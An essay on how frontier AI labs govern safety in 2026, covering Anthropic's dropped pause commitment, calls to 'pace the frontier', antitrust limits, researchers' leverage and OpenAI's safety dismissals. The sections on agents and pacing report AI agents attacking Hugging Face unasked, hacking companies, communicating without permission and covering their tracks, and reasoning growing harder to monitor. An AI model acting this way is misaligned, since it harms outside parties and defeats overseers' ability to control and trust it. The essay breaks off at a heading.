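In September 2023, Anthropic became the first lab to publish a safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic committed to pausing development and release if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

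The promise always had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace through the policy's footnotes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023, the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, the second version of the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic would also press the US government to act.

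On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pause commitment altogether in version 3.0. Its main reason was that if it stopped while others continued, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research (the problem in the first table).

Anthropic also said that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were so slow that stronger models were available before the studies ended. The company added that the US government had become less interested in regulating AI, and that no lab could meet the most demanding security standards alone. The research organisation RAND describes the highest standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently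 not possible".

The old policy also gave Anthropic a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

The security standard is a real obstacle, and an ambiguous threshold is a poor trigger for a pause. Competition is a weaker reason, because Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. By 2026 it was much closer to having to give something up to keep that promise. Anthropic said it was restructuring the policy before its models reached the higher levels.

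### What replaced the promise

Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. On its own, it promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse and the theft of its model weights. Stronger security against governments has become a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports on its models and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding goals that it grades itself on.

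Williams and Freund work at GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, but wrote in a personal capacity. They disliked the change at first because it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They viewed it more favourably after studying it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. They also valued the Risk Reports, because no other lab explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

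They still objected that Anthropic had let people believe the old promise was binding, and they warned that other labs might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also complained that Anthropic would mostly be judging its own progress, since outside review of the reports is required only in narrow circumstances. They argued that if the problem was that stopping alone would put any lab at too great a disadvantage, the company should also have campaigned harder for regulation.

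On 18 November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, lawyers and technologists published a much harsher verdict, *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of warning about recursive self-improvement while racing to achieve it first, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, who is known online for wanting AI to advance faster. In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety announced that it had signed too. The non-profit had organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk that Dario Amodei signed.

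The charge that Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges" is only partly fair. The company announced version 3.0 of its safety policy publicly and explained at length what had gone wrong with the earlier versions. But it had put the exception to its most famous promise in a footnote, and many people learned how conditional the promise was only when the company dropped it.

A chief executive can avoid this kind of damage by stating the exceptions as prominently as the promise. A useful commitment also specifies the test that triggers it, who judges the result and the procedure for changing it. Without these details, employees and investors may rely on a promise that the chief executive does not expect to keep.

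### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar exception. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly announce the change. It must also remain more protective than the other developer and share information to support that claim.

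The reasoning is that OpenAI's refusals prevent little harm if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. A clause like this also makes the company less likely to abandon the policy under pressure. But several labs could each decide that they were adding only a little to a danger someone else had created, and the least careful lab would then influence everyone's safeguards. OpenAI promises to keep its safeguards stronger than that lab's, which limits the decline, but safeguards only slightly better than very weak ones may still be inadequate.

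Under its new policy, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and the cost is comparable. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its model adds little to existing risks, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. That requirement makes it harder for a chief executive to use a rival's carelessness as an excuse without anyone noticing.

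### Amodei's call to slow down

In June 2026 Anthropic said it would favour a pause if well-resourced labs in several countries stopped under the same conditions, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI replied that no single lab should decide the pace of AI, and that democratic governments must set the rules, according to The Inquirer (2026). Neither company's position required it to slow down on its own.

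On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that labs must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

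Amodei thought a 2023 proposal to pause AI made little sense because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Current models can, so researchers can study the problem directly. He thinks an extra year or two of that work could greatly reduce the danger.

The essay sets out three steps:

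- Each lab gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

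Only the step on evaluators committed Anthropic to anything immediately. The other two depend on competitors and governments.

Sam Altman replied the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). The four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Demis Hassabis had already said in January 2026, while he still ran Google DeepMind, that he would probably support a pause if every other company and country joined it.

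A chief executive gives up very little by agreeing in this way. Musk had also signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, and he announced xAI less than four months later. OpenAI's commitment to accept embedded evaluators as well, reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026), was a more useful sign. These evaluators would have desks, access badges and company laptops. Huamani also found that some technology leaders resented the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety without outside help.

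### What Anthropic has done since

In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to let METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, assess its models and safety practices. The following month METR reported publicly that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Without that report, rival labs and the public would have had to rely on Anthropic's own account of how far recursive self-improvement had gone.

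Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), proposes five principles for legislation and describes steps Anthropic has voluntarily taken towards them. The table lists each principle beside Anthropic's closest existing practice.

| Principle | What Anthropic does |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Publishes Risk Reports every three to six months |
| Testing and auditing | Has an outsider check each year whether it followed its main safety procedures |
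| Embedded evaluators | Gives METR access |
| A speed limit on recursive self-improvement | Waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones |
| Pacing the frontier | Delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks |

The waiting period is meant to stop each new model from immediately speeding up work on its successor. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first and to let an agency extend it. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) treats the difference as a sign of the pressure on labs to satisfy investors, and adds that Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time.

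Häggström calculates that the wait would add up to 84 days over six generations of models. That overstates the delay, because it assumes that all progress stops during each wait, when researchers can carry on with the previous model. If a new model let them work 25% faster, they would do in 14 days with the old model what takes about 11 days with the new one, so the wait would delay them by only about three days. A 90-day wait would delay them by 18. The delay would be longer if the new model sped up their work much more, which is when a speed limit would matter most.

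The postponed pretraining run is a larger concession. Anthropic moved its start from November to January and promised to wait longer if it was still dissatisfied with its safety and security. During the delay, it moved staff into security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he called six weeks "very substantial" for labs that are rarely more than a few months apart.

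Six weeks is long enough to be a believable sacrifice, but outsiders cannot easily tell how large a sacrifice it was, because chips not used for pretraining could serve customers, and Anthropic had been short of chips for that. The delay also shows that a lab can slow down alone for at least a few weeks without collapsing. This weakens the argument Anthropic gave for dropping its promise to pause, although it doesn't show that a lab could survive a delay of a year.

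### Whether a careful lab can pull its rivals along

Amodei justifies staying at the frontier by what he calls a "race to the top", in which a careful company makes its rivals more careful. In the November essay he gives hiring as an example. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few people have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

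He admits that the method works better for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is therefore encouraging two races, one towards better safety practices and another towards superintelligence. Mowshowitz believes that Anthropic's own standards are still far too low. If he is right, the improvement in safety practices does not justify speeding up the race to superintelligence.

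The spread of safety frameworks after 2023 is decent evidence for Amodei's side, but those frameworks were fairly easy to adopt. Rivals have less reason to copy a practice that delays them by months, and the first real test will be whether any of them adopts a waiting period.

### Staff and compute for safety

Extra time reduces risk only if people use it for safety work, so a chief executive also has to decide how many researchers and chips to give that work. In 2023 OpenAI promised it 20% of the company's compute but didn't keep the promise, so even a generous commitment can be misleading.

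Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the share of its compute set aside would have shrunk quickly, because the promise covered only compute the company had secured by July 2023. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, wrote in January 2026 that the company's compute had grown from about 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 1.9 in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 amount would have been about 2% of the 2025 amount. A lasting commitment has to be a share of the compute the lab has each year.

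There are few current figures for how much frontier labs spend on safety. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, reducing and publicising risks, but that could mean almost any amount. In August 2026 OpenAI estimated the cost of its internal monitoring, but the estimate covers only that safeguard and leaves out research. For comparison, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues urged large technology companies in 2024 to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use (*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*).

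Any such figure depends on what the lab counts as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer and also easier to sell. Security protects the company's secrets as well as keeping model weights from being stolen and used to harm the public. A lab could therefore reach a third by relabelling work it would have done anyway. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic commit to minimum staffing or spending for the goals on its safety roadmap, which would tie the money to particular results. The chief executive could also report separately on safety work that has no commercial use, since that is the easiest to cut when the lab is behind.

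### The antitrust obstacle

US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, which could include a deal between two labs to ease the competition between them by slowing down together. A deal to delay better products can look much like a deal to raise prices, because customers get less for their money in both cases. A lab may decide on its own to slow down, but it takes on legal risk if it does so in return for a rival's promise.

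The endorsements of September 2026 led to a lawsuit within nine days. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports the suit's claim that the four companies coordinated a slowdown at the expense of paying subscribers. Companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) likewise call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

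Most specialists think that labs can cooperate on safety without an antitrust exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of them opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the authorities. A lab can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently expects to challenge a plan. Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the public debate suggests.

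But good intentions may not be enough to protect an agreement on pace. One of the Chamber's experts pointed to a 1978 Supreme Court decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. Labs that agreed to share test methods or warn one another about security flaws would face much less legal risk than labs that agreed on when to train their next models.

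A chief executive should therefore involve antitrust lawyers before discussing pace with a rival, and avoid private understandings. A lab takes less risk by publishing its own rules and letting outsiders check them. Doing so also provides, without an agreement, some of the trust that the second game requires.

### Whether chief executives should set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the media scholar Dave Karpf rejects the idea that Amodei, or any other head of a lab, should decide how fast AI develops. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that he can revise them when they hinder the company. Amodei asks governments to require tests that Anthropic already carries out. Karpf also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone selling the company's shares.

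Karpf is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have government authority. An evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's staff, does similar work and earns a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for a job there. If the industry pays evaluators well enough to prevent this, they depend on the companies they check. Karpf compares the result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001.

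METR's finding about the speed of Anthropic's progress suggests that evaluators can publish something useful without legal powers. But the finding was not about a broken promise, and nobody yet knows how the company would treat evaluators who reported one. A government could reduce the problem by collecting a fee from every lab, choosing the evaluators itself and forbidding them to join a lab for some years afterwards.

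Amodei agrees with part of the objection, since he wants Congress to make his five principles law and to let states go further. In the first table, racing beats slowing down by one point whatever the other lab does, so a legal penalty for racing worth slightly more than one point would make slowing down the better choice for both. The labs wouldn't need to trust each other or make an agreement that might break antitrust law. The penalty would have to be large, because a fine of a few million dollars is small compared with the revenue from a leading model.

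An American law would not cover DeepSeek or the other Chinese labs. Amodei wants the United States to seek a safety agreement with China while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips. The restrictions are meant to keep American labs far enough ahead that they can slow down safely, but they may also make China less willing to cooperate.

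## Leading researchers who can leave or object

A chief executive needs the cooperation of a lab's researchers to change its pace. Researchers can refuse a project, complain to the board, speak to the press or join a rival. In 2023, OpenAI employees brought Sam Altman back by threatening to leave, and employees could also use that threat against a chief executive.

### Why researchers are hard to replace

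OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) lists some of the many specialised steps in improving a frontier model. Researchers design an improvement, write tests to judge it, build the software to try it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and combine the ideas that work into one large run. A failure at any step can hold up all the others, so if only two or three people at a lab understand a step well, the lab may lose weeks when one of them leaves.

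Few people have done frontier AI research. In *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 Brookings essay, a venture capitalist repeats one specialist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The essay acknowledges that the number has grown but still contrasts AI labs with ordinary technology companies, where thousands of people could fill most roles.

Standout researchers were earning $5 million or more a year, according to Brookings, shortly before Meta began offering far more. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta replied that only a few leaders had received terms on that scale. The New York Times reported that summer that Meta had hired Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, for about $250 million over four years, after he turned down half as much. The Wall Street Journal put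 OpenAI's average share-based pay in 2025 at about $1.5 million per employee.

Money does not fully explain where researchers work. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, found in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's new employees stayed for at least two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Two researchers Meta hired for its new AI lab that summer returned to OpenAI within about a month. Anthropic's reputation for safety probably helped it keep people, although its shares were also rising quickly.

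A stated mission helps a lab recruit, but it also gives employees a standard by which to judge the chief executive. Employees who joined mainly for the money will compare the lab's offer with a rival's, while those who joined to make AI safe may leave or protest over a decision that makes the lab richer.

### Shares, and the right to sell them

Labs usually pay researchers partly in shares that they earn over several years, a process called vesting. Suppose a researcher receives $12 million of shares that vest evenly over four years. If she leaves after one year, she gives up $9 million. A rival can still hire her by offering $9 million on top of a normal salary, so the shares make poaching more expensive but don't prevent it. If the share price triples, the rival has to offer $27 million. If the price falls by two thirds, $3 million is enough, and the lab may lose people when it is least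 able to pay for replacements.

Employees of a private company also need a way to turn shares into cash. In October 2025, OpenAI let current and former staff sell $6.6 billion of shares to investors, and none of that money paid for chips or research. A sale like this rewards people for staying, but some then have enough money to retire or to resign on principle. Anthropic's employees now have a public market for their shares.

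Large shareholdings let researchers afford to quit, but they also give everyone who stays a reason to keep quiet about problems that might lower the share price.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the 2024 open letter

OpenAI once used employees' shares to discourage criticism. Vox reported in May 2024 that the company asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to disparage it, and that people who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to reveal its existence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth.

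Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. Vox then published company documents that contained such provisions and bore his signature. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it was releasing them from the promise and would not cancel their shares.

A chief executive may not read every clause, but this clause let the company threaten most of what a critic owned. It worked for a while, and few former employees spoke publicly. Once the clause became known, outsiders had reason to wonder how much of that silence reflected satisfaction with the company.

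The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, as Burga (2024) reported in *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*. They asked labs to stop enforcing non-disparagement terms over risk-related concerns, to set up an anonymous way of reaching the board, regulators and an independent expert body, to support open criticism, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed. They argued that whistleblower law was too narrow because it mostly protected people who reported illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them were legal.

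Anthropic had also put non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements, and said in July 2024 that it would not enforce them. When it updated its safety policy that October, it promised not to use such terms in ways that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

### Compute and a say in policy

Researchers also want chips. A scientist with a promising idea and no compute to test it has a good reason to join a lab that can provide some. Providing it leaves fewer chips for customers, but a lab that breaks a promise of compute risks losing researchers. OpenAI never gave one of its safety teams the share of compute it had promised, and the team's leaders resigned.

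A lab can restrict one project more easily without leaving researchers idle when chips can be moved to other projects. When OpenAI tightened the security rules for its Astra model on 7 August 2026, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2% in a week. OpenAI's September report shows that other models took up about 85% of the difference. This kept people working, but restricting the most dangerous model hardly reduced the total amount of reinforcement learning.

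Giving researchers a say in policy costs less money but restricts the chief executive more. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, more than 1,000 employees of leading labs, including 394 at OpenAI, signed an open letter asking for slower development. The letter used the word "pacing", which Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI safety researcher, had coined. By mid-September, Dario Amodei and Altman were both using it to call for a slowdown. The order of events suggests the staff helped set the executives' agenda, though the attack would have put pressure on both men anyway.

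Brookings suggests that employees could ask for more formal influence, such as a representative on the board or a council that management must consult. Either would give the board another source of information but slow some decisions. An employee director would owe the company the same duties as other directors. Consultation fails when the chief executive has already decided, because staff soon learn that objecting makes no difference.

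### Reporting a concern inside the lab

A researcher who finds a problem would normally tell a manager first, but needs another way to report it if the manager caused the problem or ignores it. OpenAI has a policy for raising concerns and a hotline that accepts anonymous reports. Under Anthropic's 2024 safety policy, staff could anonymously report possible breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and reports about that officer's conduct went to the board.

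Anonymous reporting channels take investigators' time and produce some false alarms. Their anonymity is also limited, because a report about an unpublished test result may narrow the possible sources to the few people who saw it. A hotline offers little protection if its reports go to the executive whose decision caused the complaint.

A chief executive can make it more likely that safety concerns are raised and addressed by having someone outside management read every safety report, giving the person who filed it an answer by a fixed date, and telling the board how many reports arrived and what came of them. A year without reports is only weak evidence that a lab has no safety problems.

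### Open disagreement at Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old pretraining researcher, resigned on 8 September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post that Revkin (2026) reproduces in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Coxon thought the labs' safety work was too weak for the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not decide by themselves whether to build such AI systems.

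Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. His personal estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade was above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

People had resigned from labs with similar warnings before. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that this time important staff still at the company publicly agreed. Such candour is awkward for a chief executive who is about to sell shares to the public. But trying to silence Hubinger would have confirmed much of what Coxon said, and other researchers would have concluded that they had to leave before they could speak.

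Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes the dilemma of the colleagues who stayed. If they stop, less conscientious people take their place, but if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. Benton wanted outsiders to be able to see what labs were doing, and announced that he would join METR. METR now has access to Anthropic, so a researcher who leaves may end up working for the organisation that inspects the lab.

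### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) quotes the company's first explanation, that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The company did not say what the information was.

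A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. The table combines the letter with their public posts, which NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes.

| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Researcher's account of the dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Technical contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing |
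| Mikita Balesni | Joint commitments with other labs to keep AI reasoning readable by monitors | OpenAI said he spoke too much to outside safety groups; he says he removed sensitive details and kept his managers informed |
| Jasmine Wang | Written arguments for why a system is safe enough | OpenAI objected that she had opened an executive's email; she says she clicked on it by accident, through access she had asked IT to remove, and reported it within minutes |

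OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told NPR that all three had broken its rules more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. An unnamed research leader wrote to staff that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. Balesni called the stated reasons a pretext. METR declined to comment.

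Outsiders cannot settle this from what either side has published. A lab has to protect its secrets, and an employee can break a confidentiality rule for admirable reasons. OpenAI may have had legal or privacy reasons for saying little in public, but that would not explain why it would refuse to tell Korbak in writing what he had done wrong. The researchers say in their letter that policies for the Hugging Face investigation were "being developed in real time". If so, the rules were less clear than OpenAI claims, though that would also make it easier to break one in good faith.

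The dismissals did harm even if OpenAI was right about the facts. Korbak had been trying to find out why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor, one of the main weaknesses OpenAI disclosed when it released Astra. The three also warned that former colleagues were now afraid to do things that had been normal a month before. Staff who do not know what is allowed will avoid outside evaluators altogether, and even evaluators who work in the company's offices learn little if nobody wants to talk to them.

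OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations to give outside auditors the access it had promised, keep its models' reasoning readable, and support open discussion between its researchers and others. The letter also asked for written rules on working with outside groups. OpenAI repeated its old board's mistake of giving no examples, this time with people who had far less power than Altman to fight back. Before dismissing anyone who does safety work, a chief executive should give that person the specific charge in writing, hear the answer, and have someone independent of management review both.

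### Whether safety-minded staff should leave

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI within days of the dismissals, although TechCrunch reported no connection between them. He had spent three and a half years at the company and led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He told NPR that the "culture is broken", as Simon (2026) reports in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*.

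Robinson objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing a model, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted the kind of rigour found in nuclear plants. OpenAI replied that it was continuing to strengthen its safety measures. A new hotline would not resolve an objection like this, because Robinson was not reporting a breach of the rules.

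On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He argues that safety work inside the labs is not doing enough to slow the race, and sometimes conflicts with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. He admits that he once believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He has an interest in the outcome, since he invites readers to join efforts like LawZero, his non-profit, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million.

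Bengio concedes that employees have far more information and resources than the public, which is the main reason to stay. They can test a model before its release, and they may be the only people who notice that a result looks wrong. Brookings adds that when people resign because they cannot change a company's direction, others take their place, often with similar ideas. On that view, a resignation delays the lab somewhat but does little to change its plans.

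The argument for leaving is stronger for someone like Coxon, whose work made models more capable, than for someone who tests them. When a pretraining researcher leaves the industry, the competing labs lose a scarce skill, but a lab that loses a safety researcher may release the same model with less scrutiny. Safety staff can still do more good outside if managers routinely ignore them or if their presence mainly reassures the public. They might ask themselves when their work last delayed or changed a release.

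Staff who stay can also threaten to leave, but they can use that threat only once. The threat is more effective if they decide in advance what would make them go. Otherwise they may adapt to each new compromise, as Bengio says he did. In a Time magazine passage that Bengio quotes, Coxon describes colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and tried only to make their own part of it safer.

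### Managing AI agents as research staff

Researchers now share their work with AI agents. According to OpenAI's September report, in mid-August the agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices.

A second *Research acceleration* report from OpenAI (2026), published on 18 November, put the median at $2,400 a day. That would come to about $600,000 over a year of 250 working days, though OpenAI pays less than list price for its own models. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. Over the same 250 days, one person's agents would use nearly $6 million of AI, more than the pay package that distinguished a star researcher in early 2025.

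OpenAI estimated that in October its agents, working without help, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved checking training runs, but only a quarter of those that involved writing the code that runs models for users.

A success rate of 46% still leaves much for people to do. If a project needs three such tasks in a row and each succeeds independently, agents have about a 10% chance (0.46³) of finishing it unaided, up from about 1% in March. OpenAI's earlier report found that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Agents did very little high-level planning, and people still set priorities and decided whether to pause.

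The chief executive's staffing decisions therefore become partly decisions about compute. A lab may gain little from adding researchers without agents for them to work with, or agents without people to direct and check them. Agents also need limits on which systems they can enter, a named person responsible for what they do, and records they cannot alter, because a manager cannot rely only on an agent's own account of its actions. NPR notes that over the summer OpenAI's agents hacked into companies, communicated with one another without permission and tried to cover their tracks.

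OpenAI says that fewer researchers now ask colleagues for help with failed experiments, and one support team has stopped holding its help sessions. Fewer of these conversations saves time, but they also let people notice what others are working on and ask whether it is wise.

### Whether agents weaken the staff's power to object

Researchers' threats to leave work only if the lab cannot carry on without them. At present it could not for long, because AI agents depend on researchers to choose the work, rescue failed tasks and judge the results. Agents may even make the best researchers more expensive, since a rival that hires someone who directs agents well gains the output of a small team.

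That protection does not extend equally to everyone. A researcher whose job consists of well-defined tasks is easier to replace than in 2023, and so has less influence. If a lab that once needed 700 people eventually needs only 50 to direct its agents, those 50 could organise more easily. But the chief executive could also choose them for loyalty, or pay each of them enough to overlook much of what they would otherwise object to. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher working under human supervision by March 2028. If it succeeds, the threat of a mass resignation may become much less effective.

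Fewer people would also know what the lab was doing. Any of 20 people working on a dangerous experiment might report it or refuse to take part, but if one person runs it with 20 agents, that person may be the only human who knows about it. Benton fears that a lab could lose control of its systems without the public finding out. A chief executive who wants to preserve a check on his own decisions could require a second researcher to review high-risk work done by agents, and give embedded evaluators direct access to the agents' records. Both measures would slow the lab down relative to rivals that skipped them.

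## Speaking in public and dealing with governments

Customers, investors, staff and officials all hear what a chief executive says in public. A warning meant for voters can alarm shareholders, impress customers or give a government a reason to restrict the product. In 2026 Anthropic fell out with the US government over how the military could use Claude, and later over who could use its newest models.

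### Why the heads of labs warn about their own products

There are three common explanations for these warnings. The speakers may believe them. They may want rules that favour their own companies, which would be a form of regulatory capture. Or they may be promoting their product, since saying that it could end civilisation also implies that it is very capable.

Several founders of frontier AI labs warned about AI's dangers before they had anything to sell. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei co-wrote at Google in 2016, was more modest and dealt mainly with accidents, such as a cleaning robot knocking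 over a vase.

These statements are good evidence that the fear came before the marketing. They do not rule out self-interest, because the same fear helped OpenAI attract its first researchers and donors.

Altman's support for regulation has changed much more than his stated view of the danger. In May 2023 he asked the US Senate to create an agency to license the most capable models. Time magazine reported the following month that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous", but by July 2026 he was proposing that outsiders test models before release.

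Amodei has been more consistent, and his positions have hurt him more. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". But a company that wanted favours from regulators would not normally pick a fight with the administration that appoints them. Anthropic's most damaging fight, though, was about surveillance and weapons, so it is better evidence that Amodei will accept losses to keep a limit than that he believes AI could cause extinction.

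Umoh argues in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that a company's warnings must at some point change what it does. Anthropic's delay of one training run meets that standard, though it is a small sacrifice compared with the danger Amodei describes.

Self-promotion is a better explanation for lab heads' announcements about what a model can do than for their talk of extinction. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, large companies also learned how good the model was. But few customers would choose a supplier because its chief executive thinks the technology might cause human extinction. Lab heads probably mean most of what they say and also benefit from some of it, but their sincerity doesn't mean the rules they ask for are good.

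### What investors and the public heard

Anthropic's prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly, among the many dangers such filings routinely list. Amodei has been much more specific in public, including in his essays on pacing. In September 2025 he put the chance that things go "really, really badly" with AI at 25%.

The larger difference between Anthropic's messages to the public and to investors was about speed. Amodei told the public that capabilities must advance more slowly, and a month later Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it must expand its revenue rapidly. Anthropic could slow capabilities and still grow revenue by selling more of its existing models, but only while customers do not leave for a better one.

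The public already tends to distrust AI companies. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 59% of US adults had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, as did 55% of the AI experts Pew surveyed. In a Gallup survey that year, 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. Neither survey covered individual chief executives, and both came before the incidents and warnings of 2026. They suggest that when a chief executive calls for regulation, the public will support the idea but doubt the executive.

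### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

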